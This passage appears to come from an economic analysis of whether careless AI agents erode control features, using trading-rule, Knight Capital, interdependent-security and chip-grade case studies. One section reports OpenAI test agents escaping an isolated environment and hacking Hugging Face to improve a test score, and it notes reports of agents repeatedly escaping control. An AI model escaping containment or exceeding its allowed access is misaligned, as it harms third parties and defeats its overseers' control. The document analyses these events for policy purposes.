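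The models apply more directly to product launches. A seller that spends two months testing its stop command may lose customers to one that skips the tests, so offices could end up with a worse stop command even though they aren't in a contest themselves. This is more likely if customers stay with the first agent they buy. If they can easily switch, the careful seller loses much less by launching two months late.

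### Trading without checks

US share trading is a better test of control features because its fastest firms were already using automated systems with and without them. Customers normally trade on an exchange through a broker-dealer, an exchange member that trades for itself or for clients. Every order carries the broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for the order.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, described how some brokers lent out their identifiers in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the November 2010 release that introduced Rule 15c3-5. It distinguished three arrangements:

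- **Direct market access:** the customer's orders pass through the broker's systems on their way to the exchange.
- **Sponsored access:** the orders bypass the broker's systems and go straight to the exchange, sometimes through another company's technology.
- **Naked access:** a type of sponsored access in which nobody applies any checks before the orders reach the exchange.

A broker that offered naked access might not know what customers were trading under its name, and it had no way to stop them. Some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

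Both conditions for following a careless rival were present. Traders competed for the same opportunities, and some systems responded in less than a thousandth of a second. Bypassing the broker could save time and money and help keep a trading strategy secret. Brokers and exchanges also competed for the traders' orders.

Estimates of how common the practice was varied widely. The SEC cited press reports in which Aite Group, a research firm, put sponsored access at 50% of average daily US share volume and naked access at 38%. Lime Brokerage, which served automated traders, put naked access at 10% to 38%. A Nasdaq executive said in 2009 that sponsored access involved a small part of the exchange's customers but could exceed 15% of its volume. A few very active firms could therefore lower the average level of control across all trades without changing anything for most customers.

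Accidents were already happening. In September 2008, mistaken orders from one market participant briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93%. A year later, Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker using Southwest's access far exceeded its credit limits. The SEC calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

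Some brokers wanted the regulator to act. Lime Brokerage called the danger to the wider system "too large to ignore", and Deutsche Bank's securities business asked for uniform guidance. Nearly all of the 47 comment letters supported the rule's general aim. This resembles the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms would all prefer caution but lose by being cautious alone. But the letters are weak evidence, because writing one takes little effort and a broker that already ran checks would profit from a rule that slowed its competitors.

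Nasdaq had also proposed its own rule requiring controls from brokers that offered direct or sponsored access. The SEC approved it in January 2010, but Nasdaq then delayed the start until 360 days after approval. An exchange that tightens its rules alone risks losing orders to other exchanges, though Nasdaq may have had other reasons for waiting.

Rule 15c3-5 covered every exchange and alternative trading system, which meant that traders couldn't avoid it by moving their orders. The SEC gave this as one of its aims, calling the danger regulatory arbitrage, the practice of choosing a location, legal form or product label in order to fall under laxer rules. The rule requires brokers to:

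- block orders that exceed limits on credit or capital, or that appear to be mistakes;
- block orders that break legal requirements or that the customer isn't allowed to place;
- let only authorised people use the trading systems;
- send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades;
- review the controls at least once a year and have the chief executive certify them.

With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks, and those on orders must run before the order reaches the market. That made naked access illegal. The SEC required limits that software can apply, because requiring a person to approve each order would have ended high-speed trading too. Since every broker has to apply these limits, the delay they add is no longer a reason to choose a careless broker.

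A notice in the Federal Register (2011) gave brokers more time to build and test the controls. It postponed the deadline for the credit and capital limits, and for all the rule's requirements on bonds and similar securities, from July 14 to November 30, 2011. The July deadline still applied to the other requirements.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, more than a year after the rule's first deadline, it lost over $460 million because of a fault in one of its automated systems. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

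The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had prepared by writing new code for its order router, software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to trading venues. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the code. Knight had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check the work.

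The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code this function relied on to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the function on. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, the eighth server kept sending smaller orders to the market even after it had filled the originals.

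The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion.

Several simple controls could have limited the damage. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the router. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, so it depended on someone watching the screen and knowing the limits. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

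According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. NYU Law's database of enforcement cases also lists a censure, a cease-and-desist order, and a requirement to hire an independent consultant. The fine was less than 3% of what the accident had cost the firm.

Knight therefore had a strong financial reason to install these controls, even without a regulator. Most of them would have slowed it little or not at all. The failures the SEC lists look more like neglect than an attempt to keep up with a careless rival. Advisor.ca, a Canadian financial news site, reported the SEC's finding that Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, when it should have asked how the router might malfunction. The programme's fixed starting date may have added some pressure, but Knight had left the unused code on its servers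 for nine years.

### Investors outside the contest

Knight's mistake affected people who had no part in high-speed trading. In 75 of the 154 stocks, its orders accounted for more than 20% of trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of all trading. The SEC found that some other market participants got worse prices than they would have without Knight's orders, while others got better ones.

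There is little sign that the controls on ordinary investors' orders got worse. Knight had checks against mistaken orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled customers' orders internally. The fault was in the router, which handled orders after they had passed those checks. Before the rule, the SEC associated trading with little broker involvement particularly with sophisticated institutions. Even by the highest estimate of naked access, 62% of share volume went through some check before the trade.

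On this evidence, carelessness spread among firms that competed on speed, while other investors kept their controls but suffered some of the effects on prices. This weakly favours separate tiers. The estimates come from a short period around 2009 and don't show whether naked access was still growing. The SEC banned it before anyone could see how far it would have spread.

Checks before trading have stayed in place since then, but the law requires them. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, says in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that periodic tests of the controls are the basis for the chief executive's annual certificate. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* (2025) reports that the SEC extended the rule's paperwork requirements unchanged that September. High-speed traders and their brokers have thus worked under compulsory automatic limits for well over a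 decade, so competition over speed doesn't have to eliminate every control. It is much less certain that brokers would have kept those limits without the rule.

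## Checking whether one careless agent lowers everyone's safety

AI agents can harm people outside the organization that uses them, as Knight Capital's faulty trading orders did. An office that requires approval before its own agent deletes files may still lose them if a supplier's agent can delete files from the same storage without approval.

A careless neighbour could expose the office to harm, and it may also make the office's own approval step less worth paying for. Only the second effect would push the market toward careless agents, so this test has to measure it separately from the harm.

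### Three ways to combine care

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three rules for how individual contributions determine how much of a good a whole group gets. In the formulas, xᵢ is member i's contribution and X is the amount everyone shares.

| Rule | Formula | Agent risk that roughly fits |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | X = min xᵢ | Several agents hold the password to one database, and a leak by any of them exposes all of it |
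| Sum | X = Σ xᵢ | Agents flood a job site with applications, and each one that holds back reduces the load a little |
| Best shot | X = max xᵢ | One careful team finds a flaw in software that everyone's agents use and publishes the repair |

In a weakest-link problem, the least careful member determines the whole group's safety. Suppose four offices each take care at level 8 and a fifth at level 2. Safety is 2 under the weakest-link rule, 34 under the sum rule and 8 under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, the four careful offices gain nothing from care above level 2, so each could drop to 2 and save money without making anyone less safe. The result would be a race to the bottom even though the offices don't compete for anything.

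But the careless office has an unusually good reason to improve, since every step it takes raises the safety of all five. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, argue that free riding, or leaving the effort to others, should be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. If the careless office is an advertising firm that loses $1,500 a day by waiting for approvals, though, it may prefer to stay at level 2 and accept its share of the damage.

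Few agent risks follow the weakest-link rule exactly. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats that rule as the extreme case of "weaker-link" goods, for which low contributions matter most but higher ones still count. Also, much of what control protects isn't shared. An approval step protects an office's files from the office's own agent, however careless other buyers are. A useful model therefore needs to include both the harm a buyer's own agent does and the harm from outside.

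### Two neighbours

Kunreuther and Heal (2002) built such a model in *Interdependent Security*. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen its passengers' luggage when a bomb can also arrive in a bag transferred from another airline.

The same model applies to two offices whose agents share storage. Each office can pay c for control features that prevent all harm by its own agent. Without them, its agent causes the office a loss L with probability p. If the neighbour's agent has no control features, it causes the office the same loss with probability q, whatever the office has bought for itself. An office can suffer the loss only once, because the same files can't be deleted twice.

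When the neighbour has control, the office pays c for control or expects to lose pL without it. It buys control if

c < pL

When the neighbour has none, the office's expected cost is c + qL with control and pL + (1 − p)qL without. The factor (1 − p) appears because the neighbour's agent can do damage only if the office's own agent hasn't done it already. Subtracting qL from both sides gives the new condition:

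c < p(1 − q)L

With L = 1,000, p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the office will pay up to 100 for control if its neighbour has it, and up to 80 if not. The table shows the office's expected cost when control costs 90.

| | Neighbour has control | Neighbour has none |
|---|---|---|
| Office has control | 90 | 290 |
| Office has none | 100 | 280 |

Each office does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria: both have control, at a cost of 90 each, or neither does, at a cost of 280 each. Offices in the worse equilibrium would be better off moving together, but neither gains by moving alone. Fudenberg and Koh's racing firms face a similar problem at intermediate hazard, though the offices here aren't racing for a prize.

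The careless neighbour adds 200 to a careful office's expected losses but reduces the value of control to that office by only 20. That 20 is pqL, the expected loss from cases in which both agents would have destroyed the same files. An office that pays 60 for control therefore keeps it, even though its total expected cost rises from 60 to 260. The controllable agent stays on the market, but the office is much less safe.

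Even the reduction of 20 depends on the loss happening only once. If each accident brings a separate loss, such as a fine for each leak, a careless neighbour does not change the value of the office's own control.

Kunreuther and Heal also show that a careful and a careless party can coexist if their costs differ enough. In this example, control would cost a bidding firm 150 and an office 60. The firm goes without it, the office buys it, and neither has a reason to change. So separate tiers can last even when harm spreads between them, but parties with identical costs and risks all end up making the same choice.

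### Many neighbours

With more neighbours, the result depends on whether the harm can reach all of them at once. A bomb explodes on only one plane. If an airline has ten careless neighbours, a dangerous bag from any one of them could go to any of ten airlines, so the chance that it reaches this one is only 0.02. The airline will then pay at most about 82 for screening, slightly more than with a single careless neighbour.

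Because a computer virus can copy itself to every machine on a network, each of ten careless neighbours passes it on with the full probability of 0.2. A buyer's chance of escaping all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so the most the buyer will pay for control falls from 100 to about 10.7. That amount approaches zero as the network grows.

The figure of 10.7 assumes a high rate of spread. Kunreuther and Heal assume q is no larger than p in networks, because a machine can pass on only what it has caught. With q at 0.1, ten careless neighbours would reduce the threshold to about 35. Agents can cause both kinds of harm. A mistaken payment usually affects one recipient, but malicious software that an agent installs on a shared server can reach everyone connected to that server.

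*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the analysis to parties that differ and worked out when one party's change sets off a cascade of others. The network figures can illustrate this, again with q at 0.2. Suppose control costs five offices 30, 45, 60, 75 and 95. With no careless neighbours, the threshold is 100, so all five buy it. Then a bidding firm that will never pay for control joins their network.

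| Careless neighbours | Most that control is worth | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | The office paying 95 drops control |
| 2 | 64 | The office paying 75 drops control |
| 3 | 51 | The office paying 60 drops control |
| 4 | 41 | The office paying 45 drops control |
| 5 | 33 | The office paying 30 keeps control |

One careless newcomer has led four of the five offices to give up control, as the race-to-the-bottom prediction describes. But no seller has copied a careless product, and the remaining office still gets the control features it had before. Those features are at risk only indirectly, because a seller with high fixed costs might withdraw them after losing four-fifths of its customers.

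### Keeping other agents out

The cascade happens only if the offices stay connected to the newcomer on the same terms. They could isolate their systems, for example by giving outside agents a separate storage area. If isolation reduces q from 0.2 to 0.02, one careless neighbour lowers the value of control only from 100 to 98. The office paying 95 then keeps its control features, so the cascade never starts. Even with ten careless neighbours, control would be worth about 82.

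Isolation also becomes more valuable when more neighbours are careless. For an office that controls its own agent, the same reduction in q saves 180 in expected losses with one careless neighbour and about 710 with ten. Kunreuther and Heal describe a similar effect for vaccination, where people have more reason to protect themselves when others don't. Some then choose the vaccine and others refuse it, even if they are all identical. A buyer surrounded by careless agents would therefore benefit from spending more on barriers, which also preserve the value of controlling its own agent.

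Barriers can be rare even when they are feasible. Kunreuther and Heal noted in 2002 that El Al was the only airline that screened bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 began its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London.

Careful parties can also refuse to deal with careless ones. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could turn away bags from any airline that doesn't screen them, perhaps through their trade association. Similarly, a marketplace could admit only agents that have a spending cap and a log. Owners of careless agents would then have a commercial reason to change, if the marketplace can recognise careless agents and can afford to lose their business. An office that blocked every outside agent would also lose orders from its customers' agents.

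Another option is to put the barrier around the agent that might cause harm. ITWeb, a technology news site, reports that Nvidia has launched a platform with safeguards outside the agent, which monitor its actions and stop it when it exceeds its limits. In the same article, the research firm IDC warns that any model can get around controls placed in its context, the text it works from. The article is evidence that companies now sell isolation for agents, but it mostly relays the views of vendors and analysts, so it can't establish how well the barriers work.

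There is also no good data for estimating p and q. ITWeb cites the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, which lists 30 incidents since 2022, ranging from deleted files to cyber intrusions. Nobody can calculate a rate from such a list without knowing how many agents were in use and how many incidents went unreported.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, but it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. As a precaution, it recommended that users replace their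 access tokens.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, it had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks and had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in deployment. The agents got out of what OpenAI called a highly isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get a better test result. They also used four accounts at four other services.

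OpenAI published a technical report in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released a 91-page analysis the same day. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so the account of earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI's own report.

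Hugging Face hadn't chosen these agents, and approval steps on its own agents would not have stopped them. In the model's terms, the harm came through q. The company's barriers failed to keep the agents out, but its spending on security still limited the damage, because its monitoring detected the intrusion and its staff shut the agents out and rebuilt the affected machines.

The incident makes isolation look less dependable, because OpenAI had strong reasons to contain its agents and failed. The company expects such incidents to become more common as more models gain these abilities. If better agents raised q behind a barrier from 0.02 to 0.1, ten careless neighbours would reduce the value of control in the network example to about 35 instead of 82. If the bidding firm were the only careless newcomer, the office paying 95 would drop control despite the barriers, but the other four would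 keep it.

After the attack, Hugging Face introduced stricter rules about what may run on its machines and faster alerts for its staff. OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls, accepting that this would slow its research, and later paused some training. These responses only weakly favour separate tiers, because Hugging Face is just one victim and almost any company would announce better security after a public break-in.

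The attack led Hugging Face to use a less restricted model. Its investigators first tried commercial models hosted by other companies, but their guardrails blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines. The company now advises others to have such a model ready before an attack, but says it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

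This is a real spillover, but it differs from a move to careless agents. Hugging Face ran the model itself, which let it avoid guardrails, the limits that developers put on users, and keep the attack data and credentials inside its own systems. Control features are different because they let users limit an agent. A buyer could want fewer refusals and still insist on a stop command and a log.

The agents were also part of a laboratory test, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. The case is therefore good evidence that one organisation's agents can harm another organisation that never chose to use them, but poor evidence of how often commercial agents will do so.

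### Making the source pay

Kunreuther and Heal consider several ways to make whoever causes harm pay for it. If an office were liable for what its agent does to a neighbour, it would buy control whenever c < (p + q)L. In the two-office example, the most an office would pay for control rises to 300, so the bidding firm for which control costs 150 would buy it too.

A fine could be much smaller. When control costs 90 but is worth only 80 to an office with a careless neighbour, any fine above 10 for going without control is enough to make it worth buying. Insurance could have the same effect if one insurer covered both offices, because it could require control from both and cut each premium by 100. Separate insurers, each expecting the other office to be careless, would cut premiums by only 80, which is less than the price of control.

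Liability depends on finding the source of the harm. After the Lockerbie bombing, investigators needed months to work out which bag had held the bomb. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it didn't know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI came forward within days, but an anonymous user of an open-weight model would have little reason to.

Courts may soon have to decide what OpenAI owes. A public-interest law group sued the company in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general followed on November 16, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the complaint, which alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. It also says that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more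 than 80 times during testing, though these incidents were not necessarily attacks. In a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), OpenAI objected that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

No court has yet ruled on California's claims. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which would hardly affect the decisions of a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. California has also asked for court orders barring the conduct and for any profits from it, and those could cost OpenAI far more.

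## Comparing consumer, industrial and military grades of the same product

An office that wants a controllable agent can buy one only if a company keeps making them. Electronics offers a precedent, because manufacturers have for decades sold the same chips in several grades, to makers of home computers and builders of satellites.

A grade is a tier with published limits. The best-known limit for chips is the range of temperatures over which the maker guarantees performance. The chipmaker Renesas lists 0 to 70°C for commercial parts, −40 to 85°C for industrial parts and −55 to 125°C for military parts. Its top automotive grade covers −40 to 150°C, so it tolerates more heat than the military grade but less cold.

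Safety equipment has grades too. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. As Rausand explains in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, it sets four levels of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). How reliability is measured depends on how often the safety function has to act. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the example of a home smoke alarm, which should have to act at most once a year, so the standard limits its chance of failing when needed. For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour.

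| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them in constant use | Chance of failing when needed, for rarely used functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

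One system often performs several safety functions. If they need different levels, the whole system must meet the highest level unless the functions are sufficiently independent of each other. This rule matters for agents because a stop command may depend on the model it is meant to stop.

### What keeps a grade on the market

Buyers pay for a higher grade when failure would be expensive, as it is in a satellite that nobody can repair. They also need a test they trust, because a military chip and a commercial one can look identical. According to Texas Instruments' *What are ratings?*, the company runs a life test on every production lot of its top space grades. It also requires burn-in for those grades, running each part under stress so that weak ones fail before sale. It requires neither test for commercial parts.

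Liability also helps keep the grades separate. According to the trade magazine Electronics Cooling, chipmakers guarantee a part's electrical performance only within the recommended conditions, so a buyer who runs a commercial chip at 110°C loses that guarantee. Some product standards restrict buyers further. Those for machinery, for example, require safety functions to meet the limits for frequent or constant use, according to Intertek.

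The last condition is enough volume to pay for separate production, and military chip buyers have struggled to meet it. Radack, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study*, report that a leading chip factory typically processes at least 30,000 wafers a month. A wafer is a disc that holds thousands of chips, and a single batch of 25 can yield about 100,000 small chips, more than most defence programmes need. Such an order uses less than a thousandth of the factory's monthly capacity, but the factory may still have to reset its equipment and assign engineers to it.

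Low sales volume should be less of a problem for offices that want controllable agents, because there are so many of these offices. The lack of a trusted test is a bigger problem for them, because no agent comes with a failure rate as well defined as those in IEC 61508.

### After the Perry memorandum

In the mid-1960s, the US Department of Defense bought more than half of all integrated circuits. Radack and colleagues write that the department paid premium prices for early access and could steer the technology. Hamilton's *Aging Military Electronics* puts the military's share at about 35% in the 1970s and 7% of domestic output by 1984. By 2016 the share was just under 1% of a world market worth $333 billion. These figures don't all measure the same market, but that can't account for such a large decline.

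Meanwhile, military specifications kept the department away from the newest products. Hamilton describes a 1980s project that spent more than a billion dollars developing dedicated military computers, which were obsolete by the time they were finished.

On June 29, 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry signed a memorandum to change this, *Specifications & Standards* (Department of Defense, 1994). It required buyers to specify the performance they needed instead of the design, or to use a non-government standard if that wasn't practicable. They could use military specifications only as a "last resort" and with a waiver. Perry wanted access to the latest commercial technology, lower costs and a larger industrial base serving both military and commercial markets. The Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement* reported his view that the old specifications had isolated defence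 companies from the rest of American business.

According to Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996), the change was expected to eliminate more than 30,000 specifications and save close to $1 billion a year. The article quoted Perry as saying that the country "cannot afford the cost of a separate defense industrial sector". GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the department had already been trying to rely less on such specifications for over 20 years, with modest success. The memorandum also left exceptions. The head of naval nuclear propulsion still chose the specifications for the Navy's reactors, and buyers could reorder items already in the inventory without a waiver.

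Major suppliers left the military market in the same years. AMD began to withdraw in 1994, and a Motorola division followed in 1996. Keller (1997) reported in *Intel set to quit military business* that Intel would stop taking military orders that December, although its chips were in the F-22 fighter and most US Navy sonar systems. Intel's marketing manager said that engineers and test space would earn a better return on other products. AMD said it wanted to concentrate on computing and communications.

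Neither company blamed the memorandum, and the military's share had shrunk long before Perry signed it. The new policy may have made leaving easier, since it directed buyers to prefer commercial products. But these suppliers would probably have left for economic reasons without it.

Their departure left equipment makers with few good options. A manager at Northrop Grumman told Keller that his group could run commercial chips below their rated speed, test them over the military temperature range, or design them out of the equipment. He called the last option unrealistic. He was also considering buying enough chips to last the equipment's lifetime. Testing whether a part works outside its stated range is called uprating, and it spread beyond the armed forces. Electronics Cooling reports that the Boeing 777 uses many uprated parts.

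Special grades survived nonetheless. Lansdale, a specialist manufacturer, acquired rights to many of Motorola's military designs and added two shifts to meet demand, according to the trade journalist McHale. Electronic Design's *QML Sets New Standards* (2005) traces the current process for approving makers of military chips to Perry's policy and reports that Texas Instruments supplied more than 3,500 types of device under it. Mishra (2005) writes that in 2002 some manufacturers began selling "Enhanced Plastic" parts, a new grade between commercial and military, as an alternative to uprating. Texas Instruments now lists nine classes of part, from commercial to space.

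This favours separate tiers, since a segment with less than 1% of the market has kept its own grades for decades. But its buyers had older technology and less choice. Radack and colleagues found that many defence suppliers made useful products with technology that was no longer leading-edge. Only companies serving commercial markets could make the most advanced designs.

Quality may have suffered too. GAO's *Space and Missile Defense Acquisitions* (2011) found that poor parts had endangered entire missions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that all 21 programmes in the audit had such problems, which delayed one communications satellite's launch by nearly two years. According to SpaceNews, GAO attributed the problems partly to the procurement reforms of the 1990s, which moved away from a quality standard that military space programmes had used for three decades.

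That is only moderate evidence against the reforms. The auditors also found poor workmanship and untested manufacturing processes, and a count of troubled programmes in 2011 doesn't show how many would have had trouble under the old rules. An earlier National Academies workshop report described the results as positive in many areas of procurement but raised concerns about specifications for materials and processes.

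### Disk drives sold as better and worse

A grade can also stay on the market without delivering the difference buyers expect. Schroeder and Gibson's *Disk failures in the real world* (2007) examined replacement records for about 100,000 disk drives from at least four manufacturers, used at supercomputing centres and internet companies. Some drives had SCSI or FC connections, which sellers commonly presented as the most reliable. Others had SATA connections, which were common in desktop computers and had a reputation for lower quality.

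According to the manufacturers' datasheets, at most 0.88% of drives should have failed each year. Customers replaced about 3% a year on average, and the rate for SATA drives was no higher than for the others. The best comparison comes from one supercomputer that used both SATA and non-SATA drives in the same environment.

| Drives in the same supercomputer | Number | Yearly failures implied by the datasheet | Yearly replacements |
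|---|---|---|---|
| SCSI, 146 GB | 3,064 | 0.58% | 3.7% |
| SCSI, 73 GB | 144 | 0.58% | 3.0% |
| SATA, 250 GB | 11,000 | 0.88% | 3.3% |

The datasheets implied that the SATA drives would fail about 50% more often than the SCSI drives. In practice, they failed at nearly the same rate. Schroeder and Gibson suggest that temperature, workload and handling may matter more than the type of drive.

Their evidence has an important weakness. In October 2006 the owner of that supercomputer had 11,000 SATA drives replaced because a lubricant had broken down, causing too many errors when writing data. The data don't record these replacements as failures, and including them would have reversed the comparison. A replacement also doesn't prove that a drive was faulty, since one manufacturer reported finding nothing wrong with 43% of returned disks. The two types of drive also did different jobs, with the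 SATA drives in a shared file system and most of the SCSI drives in the computing nodes.

The SCSI drives in this system also spun about twice as fast, so some buyers may have paid for speed and received it. Similarly, a seller of controllable agents could sell a premium tier for years on its reputation, even if its stop command worked no better than the basic product's. The continued sale of two tiers is therefore weaker evidence that they differ in controllability than a measured difference would be.

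### One part for every grade

Grades survived in such a small segment partly because manufacturers didn't have to design a separate chip for each one. Electronics Cooling explains that many used the same die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit, for commercial, industrial, automotive and military parts. Intel's 1990 data book on military products stated that the company's factories didn't distinguish between them until the wafers were finished. Military parts then got extra inspection and testing.

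The military gained from this arrangement because high-volume production made the silicon more consistent, and chips often had a margin beyond their stated limits. But the military lost control of the design, which the manufacturer chose to suit the far larger commercial market. When several market segments share a component, the largest can determine its design, while the tiers still differ in testing, packaging and the controls around the component.

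Solder shows how the largest market segment can affect what other buyers are able to get. In 2006 the European Union began enforcing limits on lead in electronics. Defence and aerospace companies were exempt, and they wanted to keep lead because pure tin can grow whiskers, thin metal hairs that cause short circuits. But many suppliers found two product lines too expensive and stopped selling the leaded versions, according to Electronic Design's *Defense And Aerospace Try To Get The Lead Back In*. PCD&F, a magazine on circuit boards, points out that the exempt military used the same supply lines as everyone else and bought too little to influence them.

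A tier with lower whisker risk still survived. Texas Instruments may put a pure tin finish on the leads of its commercial and automotive parts, but not on its military, space or enhanced grades. I-Connect007's *DoD Faces Growing Risks from Reliance on Lead in Electronics* criticizes this separation, arguing that staying with lead is one reason why US military electronics are 10 to 20 years out of date. *How the Risk of Tin Whiskers Affects Design Decisions* (Pecht, Osterman and colleagues, 2025) questions the two industries' whole approach to whiskers.

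A strict rule for most buyers, not a careless competitor, changed the products available to an exempt minority. Similarly, if the law required a working stop command in every office agent, traders might get one too, because their seller wouldn't want to maintain a version without it.

### Agents built on one base model

An agent's closest equivalent to a chip's die is its base model. The seller's software can supply part of most control features, but the rest depends on how the developer trained the model.

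| Control feature | What software around the model can do | What still depends on training |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Refuse any payment above the limit | Very little |
| Access limit | Withhold passwords and block connections | Whether the agent looks for another way in |
| Action log | Record every command and changed file | Whether the agent's stated reasons are accurate |
| Stop command | End the program and cancel its passwords | Whether the agent can leave its work in order |
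| Approval step | Hold listed actions until a person agrees | Whether the agent describes them accurately and asks about risks nobody listed |

The office's approval step before deletions can keep working after a change of base model, because ordinary software can recognise a delete command and hold it. But if the agent is about to merge two client folders that only look like duplicates, the office depends on the model to notice the risk and ask, because nobody put merging on the list of actions that need approval.

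Stopping is also difficult because, as Rausand notes, equipment may have to pass through several intermediate states before it is safe, and some equipment is safe only while something keeps controlling it. If someone stops an agent after it has moved 2,000 of 4,000 files, the drive is left half sorted. Software can end the program at once, but the office also needs either a backup or a model trained to finish the current step and report where it stopped.

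External controls reduce the damage from a worse base model only if they don't depend on that model. The agent in the earlier worked example does 100 tasks a day without approvals and makes a harmful mistake in one task in 1,000. If every such mistake is a wrongful deletion and software outside the model blocks 199 of every 200, one gets through about every 2,000 days. If a new base model makes ten times as many mistakes, the software still blocks the same share, but one gets through about every 200 days.

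If the new model also gets around the block half the time, a harmful deletion gets through every two days. Rausand lists independence among the properties of a good layer of protection, meaning that no common cause can disable both it and another layer. A model that is both more careless and better at escaping limits is such a common cause. OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that this can happen, at least with models trained and tested for cyberattacks.

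Buyers can apply the IEC 61508 rule about independence to an agent's stop command. If the command works by sending the model a message asking it to stop, the model has to be as reliable as the command should be. A much less reliable model may be acceptable if a separate machine carries out the command by revoking the agent's passwords. Sellers can provide this second kind of command for offices regardless of which base model traders prefer.

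### Whether adversarial buyers can shape the training

Features that depend on training are more exposed to other buyers' demands, because a developer may train its base model for whichever customers matter most. Ordinary workplaces far outnumber trading firms and armed forces, so adversarial buyers probably can't determine how the base model is trained through numbers alone. If the chip market is a guide, the common model would suit offices, and traders would have to adapt it or pay for a specialized one.

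But revenue can matter more than the number of customers. Hamilton notes that military customers bought only 7% of chip output in 1984, but most chipmakers still wanted their business because they bought the most advanced and profitable chips. If adversarial buyers made up 5% of an agent developer's customers and each paid ten times as much as an office, they would provide about 34% of its revenue, close to the military's share of chip purchases in the 1970s. A developer would listen to customers like that, especially if they also paid for early access.

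Even then, the developer doesn't have to give offices the traders' model. A new leading-edge chip factory costs more than $10 billion, according to Radack and colleagues, so making separate chips for a small segment is very expensive. But an AI developer can train one base model and then train copies of it differently, so that one version asks before acting and another doesn't. Other companies can do the same with an open-weight model. Separate versions should therefore be cheaper for agents than for chips, provided that later training can reliably change behavior the model learned earlier. If it can't, the offices' version will keep some of the behavior the developer trained into the model for other buyers.

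Offices that want agents to check with them could also lose out to other ordinary buyers. Most computers never had to work at −55°C, so their makers had no reason to pay for chips that could, and the military became a small part of the chip market with special needs. Similarly, most firms might come to prefer an agent that works through the night without asking questions. A developer would then train its base model for those firms, and a cautious law firm would have to buy an older model, pay for a specialist version or rely on controls around the model.

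## Comparing ship registration under flags of convenience

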